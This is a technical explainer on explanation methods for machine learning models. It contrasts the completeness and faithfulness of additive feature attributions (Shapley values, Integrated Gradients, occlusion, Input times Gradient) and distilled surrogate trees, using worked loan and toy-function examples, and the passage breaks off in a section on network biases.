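# Additive Feature Attributions and Distilled Surrogate Models: Completeness and Faithfulness in Explanations of Machine Learning Models

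## What attributions and surrogate models are, and what completeness and faithfulness mean

A machine learning model is a function that takes a set of values, called features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Some models are simple enough to understand directly. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so the coefficients show how each feature affects the output. A deep neural network can have millions of parameters, and reading them does not reveal why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI develops methods for explaining such models. Most of these methods are post hoc, meaning that they are applied to a finished model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the resulting explanations may not follow the model's true rationale. Vidal and Ferry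 (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list feature attributions and surrogate models among the common forms of explanation.

A feature attribution divides one prediction among the features. A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original and that people read in its place. Either kind of explanation is complete if its parts add up to the prediction, and faithful if it describes the model accurately. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the literature uses both "completeness" and "fidelity" as synonyms for faithfulness. But completeness and faithfulness are different properties, and an explanation can have one without the other.

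### Two explanations of one loan decision

A creditor in the United States that rejects a loan application must send the applicant an adverse action notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices as their case study because lenders now use black-box models, and the rules still require the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 30 percent probability of default, compared with an average of 10 percent over all applicants. The lender could give her a list: missed payments, +12 points; income, +9; years in her current job, −1. Or it could give her a small decision tree trained to imitate the model. The tree splits applicants first by whether they have missed two or more payments, then by income, and puts her in a group with an estimated default probability of 28 percent.

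The numbers in the list are attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution of the prediction f(x), relative to a reference input x′ called the baseline, as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i. They include a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome, at least implicitly, with what happens when the cause is absent. For an image classifier, they use a black image to represent absence. A loan application has no obvious equivalent, because an income of zero is a very bad income, which is different from having no information about income. One option is to use a distribution of baselines, such as all past applicants, and compare the prediction with the average output over it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base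 their attributions on Shapley values from game theory and start from this average, which is the prediction one would make without knowing any of the features. In the example, this average is the 10 percent.

The tree is a surrogate model. A surrogate is global if it covers all inputs and local if it covers only those near one input. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The lender's tree learned from the model's estimated probabilities, not from the records of who went on to default. The student can be an ordinary tree or a soft decision tree, whose nodes send an input left or right with learned probabilities. A reader can take in all of a small tree, and *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) describes such a tree as a global explanation of every prediction the model makes. This is true when the tree is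 itself the model, but a student tree explains its teacher only as far as the two agree.

Fidelity is the degree of that agreement on a stated set of inputs. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, give a general formula for it, an average loss over a set of inputs X:

(1/|X|) · Σ L(f(x), g(x)), summed over all x in X

Here f is the original model, g is the surrogate, and L is any measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the squared difference. A lower loss means higher fidelity. The choice of X matters because a tree could match the model closely on salaried applicants but poorly on self-employed ones. For a single input, the residual is the original model's output minus the explanation's output. The applicant's residual is 2 percentage points, which the tree cannot explain.

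The border between the two kinds of explanation is not sharp. Subhash and colleagues draw it at prediction: a surrogate returns an output for any input in its range, while a list of attributions does not, by itself, return anything. But LIME, a widely used method, fits a linear surrogate around one input and reports its coefficients as attributions, so it belongs on both sides. Lundberg and Lee treat every additive attribution as a small model by supplying a rule for reading it:

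g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

In this formula, zᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps its actual value and 0 if it counts as absent, φᵢ is its attribution, and φ₀ is the starting value. If the applicant removes the missed payments from her list, the formula gives 18 percent, but the lender's model may return a different figure.

### A function small enough to check by hand

The difficulty already shows up in a function of two features, each of which is either 0 or 1:

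f(x1,x2) = x1 + 2·x2 + 4·x1·x2

It returns 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,0), 2 at (0,1) and 7 at (1,1). Switching x1 on adds 1 when x2 is off and 5 when x2 is on, so the effect of x1 has no single value.

The last term causes this. It is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on several features jointly and that no sum of one-feature terms can reproduce. An additive model, by contrast, is a constant plus one function of each feature. For any additive model g of two features,

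g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 0,

because the constant and each one-feature term enter with a plus sign as often as with a minus sign. The same calculation for f gives 7 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 4, the coefficient of the interaction. Anyone who divides the 7 at (1,1) between the two features therefore has to decide what to do with 4 points that neither feature produces on its own.

### Completeness

Attributions are complete if they sum to the model's output minus its expected output under the baseline:

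a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x) − E[f(b)]

Here b is an input from the baseline distribution. With a single baseline input, the last term is the output at that input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) state the property in this form for random baselines. The expected output is the mean of the outputs, which can differ from the output at the mean input when features interact. For example, if half the baselines are (0,0) and half are (1,1), the mean output of f is 3.5, but putting the mean input (0.5, 0.5) into the formula gives 2.5.

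Completeness is also called efficiency in the literature on cost sharing, local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's paper, summation-to-delta for the method DeepLIFT, and conservation in work on layer-wise relevance propagation. The applicant's attributions satisfy it, since 12 + 9 − 1 = 20 = 30 − 10.

For the function f, the required totals under two choices of baseline are these:

| Input | Output | Required total, baseline (0,0) | Required total, all four inputs equally likely as baseline |
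|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| (0,1) | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| (1,1) | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |

At (1,0), even the sign of the total depends on the baseline, because the output there is higher than the output at (0,0) but lower than the average of 2.5. Attributions that sum to 1 are complete relative to (0,0) but not relative to the average, so a claim of completeness means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

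Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think it is clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number, such as when a model estimates insurance premiums from credit features. A customer who pays $300 above the baseline premium can reasonably expect the itemised reasons to add up to $300. The case for an exact sum is weaker when all that matters is which label an image classifier ranks first.

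### Other meanings of "complete"

Much of the confusion about complete explanations comes from people using "complete" to refer to something other than the sum of the attributions. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers on explainable AI, describes completeness as "the whole truth" and correctness as "nothing but the truth", and divides completeness into two kinds.

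Output-completeness is the extent to which an explanation covers the model's output, measured by how well the explanation's predictions agree with the model's. For a surrogate, this is much the same as fidelity. A table of the four values of f is perfectly output-complete, yet it attributes nothing to either feature. Complete attributions are output-complete for one input only. Adding the baseline output to the two attributions at (1,1) gives the model's output of 7, but those attributions do not determine the output at (1,0).

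Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the model's entire internal workings. A printout of every operation and parameter is at one extreme. The review places at the other extreme global surrogates that learn to give the same predictions without regard to how the original model arrives at them. A distilled tree can therefore have near-perfect fidelity and almost no reasoning-completeness. A list of attributions is no more complete, since it gives only a few numbers about one prediction.

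People may also call a list complete because it ranks every feature. "First x2, then x1" includes every feature but gives no amounts to sum. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a related and more demanding notion, analogous to recall in classification, which is whether the explanation includes all the causes that the model used. If the causes are features, any list of every feature fully meets this standard, even if the order is wrong or the model ignores some of the features.

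### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the original model. It does not depend on whether the model is right about the world or whether the explanation sounds reasonable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility because a fluent, persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output. Readers can also wrongly dismiss a faithful explanation because it looks implausible. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that someone who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell by looking whether the explanation or the model is faulty. For example, if a lender's model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, a faithful list of attributions has the postcode near the top, even if that seems unreasonable.

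An explanation can match a model in its outputs or in its internal steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. The paper's stronger notion, explanatory faithfulness, could also be called mechanistic. It requires the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer to closely match the model's activations over some distribution of data. For example, replacing the product x1·x2 in the function f with the smaller of x1 and x2 leaves all four outputs unchanged. The new formula describes f's behaviour on these inputs perfectly, but it is wrong as a description of a machine that multiplies.

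Most attribution and surrogate methods aim to explain a model's behaviour, as *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) observes of post-hoc explanation in general. Some can explain only behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues adopt an axiom that two networks with equal outputs on every input must receive identical attributions, even if their internal mechanisms differ, so attributions that obey it cannot reveal which mechanism a network uses. Researchers also test surrogates mostly on outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues, who grouped the metrics from 362 publications, list 34 references for measures that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original's and 3 for measures that compare internals. So when a tree is described as faithful to a network, readers should assume the claim concerns outputs unless told otherwise.

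Completeness does not settle any of this, because any list of numbers can be adjusted to have the right total. For the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), the attributions have to sum to 7. If two rolls of a die give 2 and 6, multiplying both by 7/8 gives 1.75 and 5.25, which sum to exactly 7. Any list whose total C is not zero can be rescaled in the same way, by multiplying each number by (f(x) − E[f(b)])/C. If C is zero, the missing amount can be added to any feature. Completeness is one equation in n unknowns, so it leaves n − 1 of the numbers free, or 9,999 of them for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. It also allows a feature to receive credit when it stays at its baseline value. At (1,0), the list (5, −4) has the correct total of 1 although x2 is at its baseline, and excluding this list requires a further rule, which Lundberg and Lee call missingness.

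When attributions add up to the output difference without any adjustment, that does provide some information. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses the gap between the sum and the output difference to measure its method's numerical error, and states that none of its experiments normalise the attributions afterwards. The gap is useful only because the attributions aren't normalised, since rescaling would make it zero even for random ones.

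A test of faithfulness has to use more than the total. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with the explanations that language models give of their own answers, suggests that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This test can be applied to three complete lists for f at (1,1): (7, 0), (0, 7) and the dice's (1.75, 5.25). Under Lundberg and Lee's rule with a starting value of 0, the lists predict 7, 0 and 1.75 for the input (1,0), where f returns 1. For (0,1) they predict 0, 7 and 5.25, where f returns 2. The dice's list has the smallest error at (1,0), and (7, 0) has the smallest error at (0,1).

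## Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, which sum by construction

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, without any rescaling. Both methods move from the baseline to the input in steps and credit each change in the output to the feature whose value changed. These changes add up to the whole difference, so the attributions do too.

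### Averaging over orders of arrival

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint payoff among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work. If employee i joins a group S, the profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change is i's marginal contribution to S, and it usually depends on who is already there. The Shapley value of employee i is i's marginal contribution on arrival, averaged over all possible orders in which the employees could arrive one at a time.

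To explain a prediction, features take the place of employees, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. This v is the value function. Suppose for now that an unknown feature keeps its baseline value. For f at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), v is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 for x1 alone, 2 for x2 alone and 7 for both. There are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Total |
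|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 |
| x2, then x1 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The total is the same in both orders because the intermediate values cancel. If n features arrive in the order 1, 2, …, n, their credits are

[v({1}) − v(∅)] + [v({1,2}) − v({1})] + … + [v(N) − v({1,…,n−1})] = v(N) − v(∅),

where N is the set of all features. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is true of any order, so the average over orders has the same total. With every feature known, v(N) is the prediction f(x), and with none known, v(∅) is the expected output under the baseline, so Shapley values are complete.

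The average can also be written as a sum over sets. A given set S comes before feature i in |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders, since the members of S can arrive in any order among themselves, and so can the features after i. This gives the usual formula for the Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

Completeness depends on these weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) mentions an alternative, the Banzhaf value, which weights all sets equally. If there are three features, and v is 1 when all three are known and 0 otherwise, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. Each feature's Banzhaf value is only 1/4, because adding the feature changes v for just one of the four sets it could join. The Banzhaf values therefore sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

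### What the axioms fix

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms for every value function with v(∅) = 0. (Subtracting v(∅) from v ensures this without changing any marginal contribution.) The first axiom, efficiency, is another name for completeness. Symmetry requires equal credit for two features that make the same contribution to every set containing neither. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never changes v gets zero credit. Linearity requires that when one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

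Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which is short enough to carry out on the running example. For any set of features T, let u_T be the value function that is 1 when all of T is known and 0 otherwise. Every value function that starts at 0 is a weighted sum of these, and for f at (1,1) the sum is

v = 1·u_{1} + 2·u_{2} + 4·u_{1,2}.

In u_{1}, x2 never makes a difference, so x1 gets everything. Likewise, x2 gets everything in u_{2}. In u_{1,2}, the two features are interchangeable, so each gets half. Linearity then gives x1 a total of 1 + 2 = 3 and x2 a total of 2 + 2 = 4.

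The weights 1, 2 and 4 are the coefficients of f, and symmetry splits the interaction's 4 points equally between x1 and x2. This is a reasonable convention, but someone who sees only "x1: 3" cannot tell that 2 of the 3 points disappear without x2.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from different axioms. In addition to completeness and missingness, they require consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that Shapley's axioms uniquely determine the value of a game v even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of v, in which only some of the players take part. This weakens the possible objection that such axioms compare the model with other models that nobody asked about.

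All of these theorems take v as given, but a machine learning model does not come with a v. Most models need a value for every feature, so someone has to decide how to evaluate the model when some features are unknown. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways of doing this and finds that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is too strong, because the uniqueness result still holds for each v. But the axioms cannot justify a list of attributions until the reader knows which v produced it.

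### Filling in the absent features

The simplest way to fill in an absent feature is to use its value from a fixed baseline input, as above. The marginal approach draws values for the absent features from the data, ignoring the known features, and averages the model's outputs. The conditional approach also averages, but only over values that fit the known features. Suppose a loan applicant is known to be 22 and her years in her current job are absent. The marginal approach may give her 30 years, taken from an older applicant, while the conditional approach uses only values that a 22-year-old could have. Many papers call the marginal approach interventional and the conditional approach observational.

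We again explain f at (1,1), with all four inputs equally likely as the baseline. With neither feature known, v is the mean output, 2.5. If only x1 is known to be 1, the output is 1 or 7, so v is 4. If only x2 is known to be 1, the output is 2 or 7, so v is 4.5. Feature x1 adds 1.5 if it becomes known first and 2.5 if it becomes known second, for an average of 2. Feature x2 adds 2 or 3, for an average of 2.5. The two averages sum to 4.5, which is 7 − 2.5.

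Chen and colleagues point out that one can also compute marginal Shapley values by using each row of data as a fixed baseline and averaging the resulting attributions. For f, the baselines (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) give the attributions (3, 4), (0, 6), (5, 0) and (0, 0), which average to (2, 2.5).

The two features are independent in this example, so the marginal and conditional approaches agree. They disagree when the features are correlated. Suppose half the data are (0,0) and half are (1,1), so that the mean output is 3.5:

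| How absent features get their values | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0,0) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Fixed baseline (1,0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Marginal, all four inputs equally likely | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Marginal, half (0,0) and half (1,1) | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Conditional, half (0,0) and half (1,1) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

All five sets of attributions are complete. On the correlated data, the marginal and conditional attributions have the same total, so checking the sum cannot distinguish them. The conditional attributions are equal because learning that x1 is 1 also reveals that x2 is 1, and vice versa, so whichever feature is added first receives the whole 3.5.

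To get 1.5 and 2, the marginal approach has to evaluate f at (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur in the correlated data. This is not a problem when f is a known formula, but a neural network's output on such inputs may mean very little. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the out-of-distribution problem. It also notes a drawback of the conditional approach, which requires an additional model of how the features are related.

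The conditional approach can also credit features that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model with features x and y whose output is y². In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is either 1 or 2, so the mean output is about 2.5. At a very rare input where both are 5, the output is 25. Either value alone identifies the rare case, so x and y get 11.25 each, although x does not appear in the formula. They found the same effect in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten features. The model did not use seven of the ten, but all seven received non-zero conditional attributions, compared with zero under a fixed baseline.

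This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v rather than the model, and learning x changes v. Completeness does carry over to the model under both approaches, because v(N) is always the prediction and v(∅) the mean output.

Whether crediting an unused feature is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use sex but does use something closely correlated with it. Marginal attributions give sex zero because the formula doesn't include it, while conditional attributions give it a share because the predictions carry information about it. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would read that share as proof that the model uses sex directly, which is an easy mistake to make from the numbers alone. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for studying the model's functional form and conditional values for studying its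 informational dependencies.

Values called SHAP may be either conditional or marginal. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation, E[f(z) | z_S], where z_S are the known features, but they suggest assuming that the features are independent to simplify the calculation. As *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) observes, in practice they therefore use the marginal version to approximate the conditional one. On the correlated data above, the definition gives 1.75 and 1.75, and the approximation gives 1.5 and 2.

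Conditional values are hard to estimate because few rows of real data match an input exactly. If no other row shares any value with the input, the first feature added is enough to identify the input's row, so it is credited with the whole difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. Averaged over all orderings, every feature then gets the same attribution, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a little noise in the data is enough to cause this. Including near matches helps, but there is no clear rule for how close they must be. Chen and colleagues prefer to train another model, such as a surrogate that learns to predict the original model's output with some features withheld. Such a model's accuracy is difficult to check, because the true conditional expectations are unknown except in very simple cases.

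A fixed baseline avoids estimation, but the choice of baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for all three. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes male as 1. Using the mean as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but the mean represents someone who is half male and half female. A single baseline also gives no credit to any feature that matches it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that with an all-zero baseline, features with values near zero never show up in the attribution map. In a photograph of a black cat, the cat could be missing from the explanation.

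Features that match the baseline get zero attribution, which can also be an advantage. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender could explain a rejection using a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other traits she can't change. Those traits then get zero, and the method divides the whole difference between her score and the baseline's among the features she can change.

### Cost and sampling error

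Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating v on all 2ⁿ sets of features, which is more than 33 million sets for 25 features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. Some kinds of model allow faster exact methods, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees. For other models, people estimate Shapley values from a random sample of feature orders or sets.

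Some of these estimates still have exactly the right total. The algorithm ApproShapley adds all the features in each sampled order, so the intermediate values cancel as before. For f at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), if x2 comes first in a share p of the sampled orders, the estimates are 1 + 4p for x1 and 6 − 4p for x2. They sum to 7 for every p, so the sampling error can't be detected from the total. A single order can give (1, 6), which is complete but wrong by 2 points for each feature. The standard error of each estimate is 2/√M for M sampled orders, or 0.2 for 100 orders.

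Another algorithm, IME, samples separately for each feature, so its estimates need not sum to the required total. One draw for each feature could give 5 for x1 and 6 for x2, which sum to 11 instead of 7. The usual correction divides the gap equally among the features. Here it subtracts 2 from each and happens to give the exact answer, (3, 4). But if the draws were 5 and 2, they would already sum to 7, so the correction would leave both estimates wrong. Chen and colleagues note that the correction is guaranteed to bring the list of estimates closer to the true values in Euclidean distance, but it can only remove the part of the error that shows up in the total.

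Of the sampling methods that Chen and colleagues compare, only ApproShapley and KernelSHAP, a regression method that constrains the attributions to sum to the correct total, guarantee completeness without adjusting the estimates afterward, but they are not always the most accurate. In tests on boosted trees, a version of KernelSHAP converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that sample each feature separately did better, probably because they can devote more of their samples to the features whose contributions vary most.

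### Integrated Gradients

Shapley's features arrive one at a time, all at once. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, moves every feature gradually and at the same time. It follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and at each point it uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. The attribution of feature i is

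IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, it is the distance that the feature moves multiplied by its average gradient along the way.

To see why these attributions sum correctly, write h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. This is the same cancellation as in the Shapley value, but with infinitely many small steps.

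The function f so far has values only at inputs of 0 and 1, and Integrated Gradients needs the values in between, so let the same formula apply to fractions. Its gradient is 1 + 4·x2 for x1 and 2 + 4·x1 for x2. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both features equal α, so

IG₁ = ∫₀¹ (1 + 4α) dα = 3 and IG₂ = ∫₀¹ (2 + 4α) dα = 4.

These attributions equal the Shapley values and sum to 7. Averaging Integrated Gradients over the four possible baselines gives 2 and 2.5, which again match the corresponding Shapley values.

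A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues use the points α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, which for f gives attributions of 3 + 2/m and 4 + 2/m. With 20 steps the total is 7.2, when it should be 7. They find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. The same check can't show whether ApproShapley has sampled enough orders, because its total is right however few it samples.

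The proof needs gradients along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that f be differentiable almost everywhere, which still allows f to have no gradient anywhere on the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cautions that path methods may not be well defined for networks that use maximum functions or ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose we replace the product x1·x2 in f with the smaller of x1 and x2. The new f has a kink wherever x1 = x2, so it has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0,0) to (1,1). A network can compute the smaller value as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) or as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1). The two networks give the same output for every input, but if the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, as is usual, the attributions, which sum to 7 in both cases, are (5, 2) for the first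 network and (1, 6) for the second.

### Why the two methods can disagree

The proof does not require a straight line. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any path from the baseline to the input keeps the axioms of Integrated Gradients, including completeness, except possibly symmetry. Each order in which Shapley values add features is also a path. For example, the order "x1, then x2" goes from (0,0) to (1,0) and then to (1,1), along two edges of a square.

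For f, the attributions depend on the area A under the path, with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis. If neither feature decreases along the path, x1 gets 1 + 4A and x2 gets 2 + 4(1 − A), so the path only affects how the 4 points of the interaction are divided. The area is 0 if x1 changes first, 1 if x2 changes first and 1/2 for the diagonal.

A path that turns back can give stranger results. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* uses one as a counterexample to the claim that only averages over paths that never turn back satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and zero credit for unused variables. The path goes from (0,0) to (1,0) through (0,1) and (1,1). f first rises by 2 as x2 increases, then rises by 5 as x1 increases, and finally falls by 6 as x2 decreases. The attributions are therefore 5 for x1 and −4 for x2, the same implausible values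 that completeness alone allowed for the input (1,0).

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path used by Integrated Gradients as the only single path that always treats symmetric variables equally. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that averages over several paths can do this too. The Shapley value is such an average, so symmetry is not a reason to prefer either method over the other.

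Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on f because f is linear in each feature separately. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the Shapley value that averages a feature's expected contribution over q from 0 to 1, where every other feature is present with probability q. For x1, the expected contribution is 1·(1 − q) + 5q = 1 + 4q, the same expression that Integrated Gradients integrates. The two methods can disagree when the function is not linear in each feature. If x1²·x2 replaces x1·x2, the four outputs at inputs of 0 and 1 stay the same, so the Shapley values are still 3 and 4. But Integrated Gradients now gives 11/3 to x1 and 10/3 to x2, which still sum to 7 but reverse the ranking of the features.

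Integrated Gradients derives from the Shapley value. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the value to games with infinitely many players, none of them individually significant. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps and treating each step as a player. As the steps get smaller, adding them in random order produces a path closer to the straight line from baseline to input, and for a smooth function the resulting attributions approach those of Integrated Gradients.

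They also show which axioms separate the methods. With continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms. Both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are unaffected by a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Shapley values with a fixed baseline follow from adding a monotonicity requirement: if the function never decreases in a feature, that feature's attribution must not fall as the feature's value rises. Integrated Gradients follows instead from a proportionality axiom, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For the function (x1 + x2)³ at (5,1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Both pairs sum to 216. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional answer a bit more principled. But for min(x1,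 x2) at (1,3) with baseline (0,0), Integrated Gradients gives everything to x1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these "somewhat subjective".

The choice between the two methods often depends on the type of model. Integrated Gradients needs a meaningful gradient, so it does not work for ensembles of decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, Shapley values take 10,000 runs of the network for each ordering of the pixels, whereas Integrated Gradients takes a few hundred gradient calculations in total. With a black baseline, Shapley values also depend on the network's outputs for images with scattered pixels blacked out, whereas Integrated Gradients uses darker versions of the whole image. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the blacked-out images could distort the attributions because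 they may be unlike anything in the training data.

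## Occlusion, Input times Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation: when the sum fails

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients need many runs of the model. Methods that use less compute run the model only on the input itself, or on the input with one feature changed. Their attributions can sum to far more or far less than the output difference.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records how much the output falls:

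aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

It then restores that feature and moves on to the next. For f at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), removing x1 lowers the output from 7 to 2, so x1 gets 5. Removing x2 lowers it from 7 to 1, so x2 gets 6. The total is 11, which is 4 too high.

Those 4 points come from counting the interaction twice. Removing either feature eliminates the whole product x1·x2, so occlusion gives each feature full credit for it. Occlusion treats every feature as if it had arrived last. If we write the value function as a weighted sum of the functions u_T, with weights c_T, the correct total is Σ c_T and occlusion's total is Σ |T|·c_T, so occlusion counts an interaction among ten features ten times.

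The total can also be too small. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) returns 0 at (0,0) and 1 at the other three binary inputs. At (1,1), removing either feature alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both features 0, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. The weights on x1, x2 and x1x2 are 1, 1 and −1, and occlusion counts the last one twice, so its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each feature 1/2. If a bankruptcy and repeated missed payments would each be enough for a model to reject a loan application, occlusion gives both of them zero.

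This matters for images, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, note that a bicycle is still recognisable with any single pixel missing, but much less so without a wheel. People therefore often cover a whole patch at a time. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and found that the main subject stood out only with the bigger squares. Occlusion also needs one run of the model per feature or patch, and Ancona and colleagues note that such methods can take hours for a single image.

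### Input times Gradient

Input times Gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many features there are. It multiplies each feature by the gradient at the input:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

Input times Gradient implicitly uses a baseline of zero. At (1,1), the gradient of f is 1 + 4 = 5 for x1 and 2 + 4 = 6 for x2. Multiplying each by its input of 1 gives attributions of 5 and 6, the same as for occlusion. Ancona and colleagues show that, with a zero baseline, occlusion equals the feature's value times its average gradient as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. Since f is linear in each feature separately, this average equals the gradient at the actual value.

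The two methods give different attributions if x1²·x2 replaces x1·x2. Occlusion still gives 5 and 6, but Input times Gradient gives 9 and 6. For any polynomial, the Input times Gradient attributions add up to the sum of the terms, each multiplied by its degree. The term 4·x1²·x2 has degree 3, so the total is 1 + 2 + 3·4 = 15.

For the redundant features, Input times Gradient does no better than occlusion. At (1,1) the quantity inside the ReLU is −1, so small changes in x1 or x2 have no effect on the output. Both gradients are 0, so both attributions are 0. This problem is called saturation.

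Terms of degree 1 count once, which suggests when the sum will be right. Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number k multiplies the output by k as well, so that f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives

Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) = f(x).

ReLU networks without biases have this property. Each linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so doubling the inputs doubles the sums and the ReLU outputs. Such a network returns 0 when every feature is 0, so its attributions are complete relative to a zero baseline. Its gradient is also constant along the line from zero to x, so Integrated Gradients with that baseline gives the same attributions but takes many times more computation.

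### The share that belongs to the biases

Most networks have biases, constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs. For example, the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has a bias of −1. At (1,1) its output is 1 and both gradients are 1, so Input times Gradient assigns the two inputs a total of 2.

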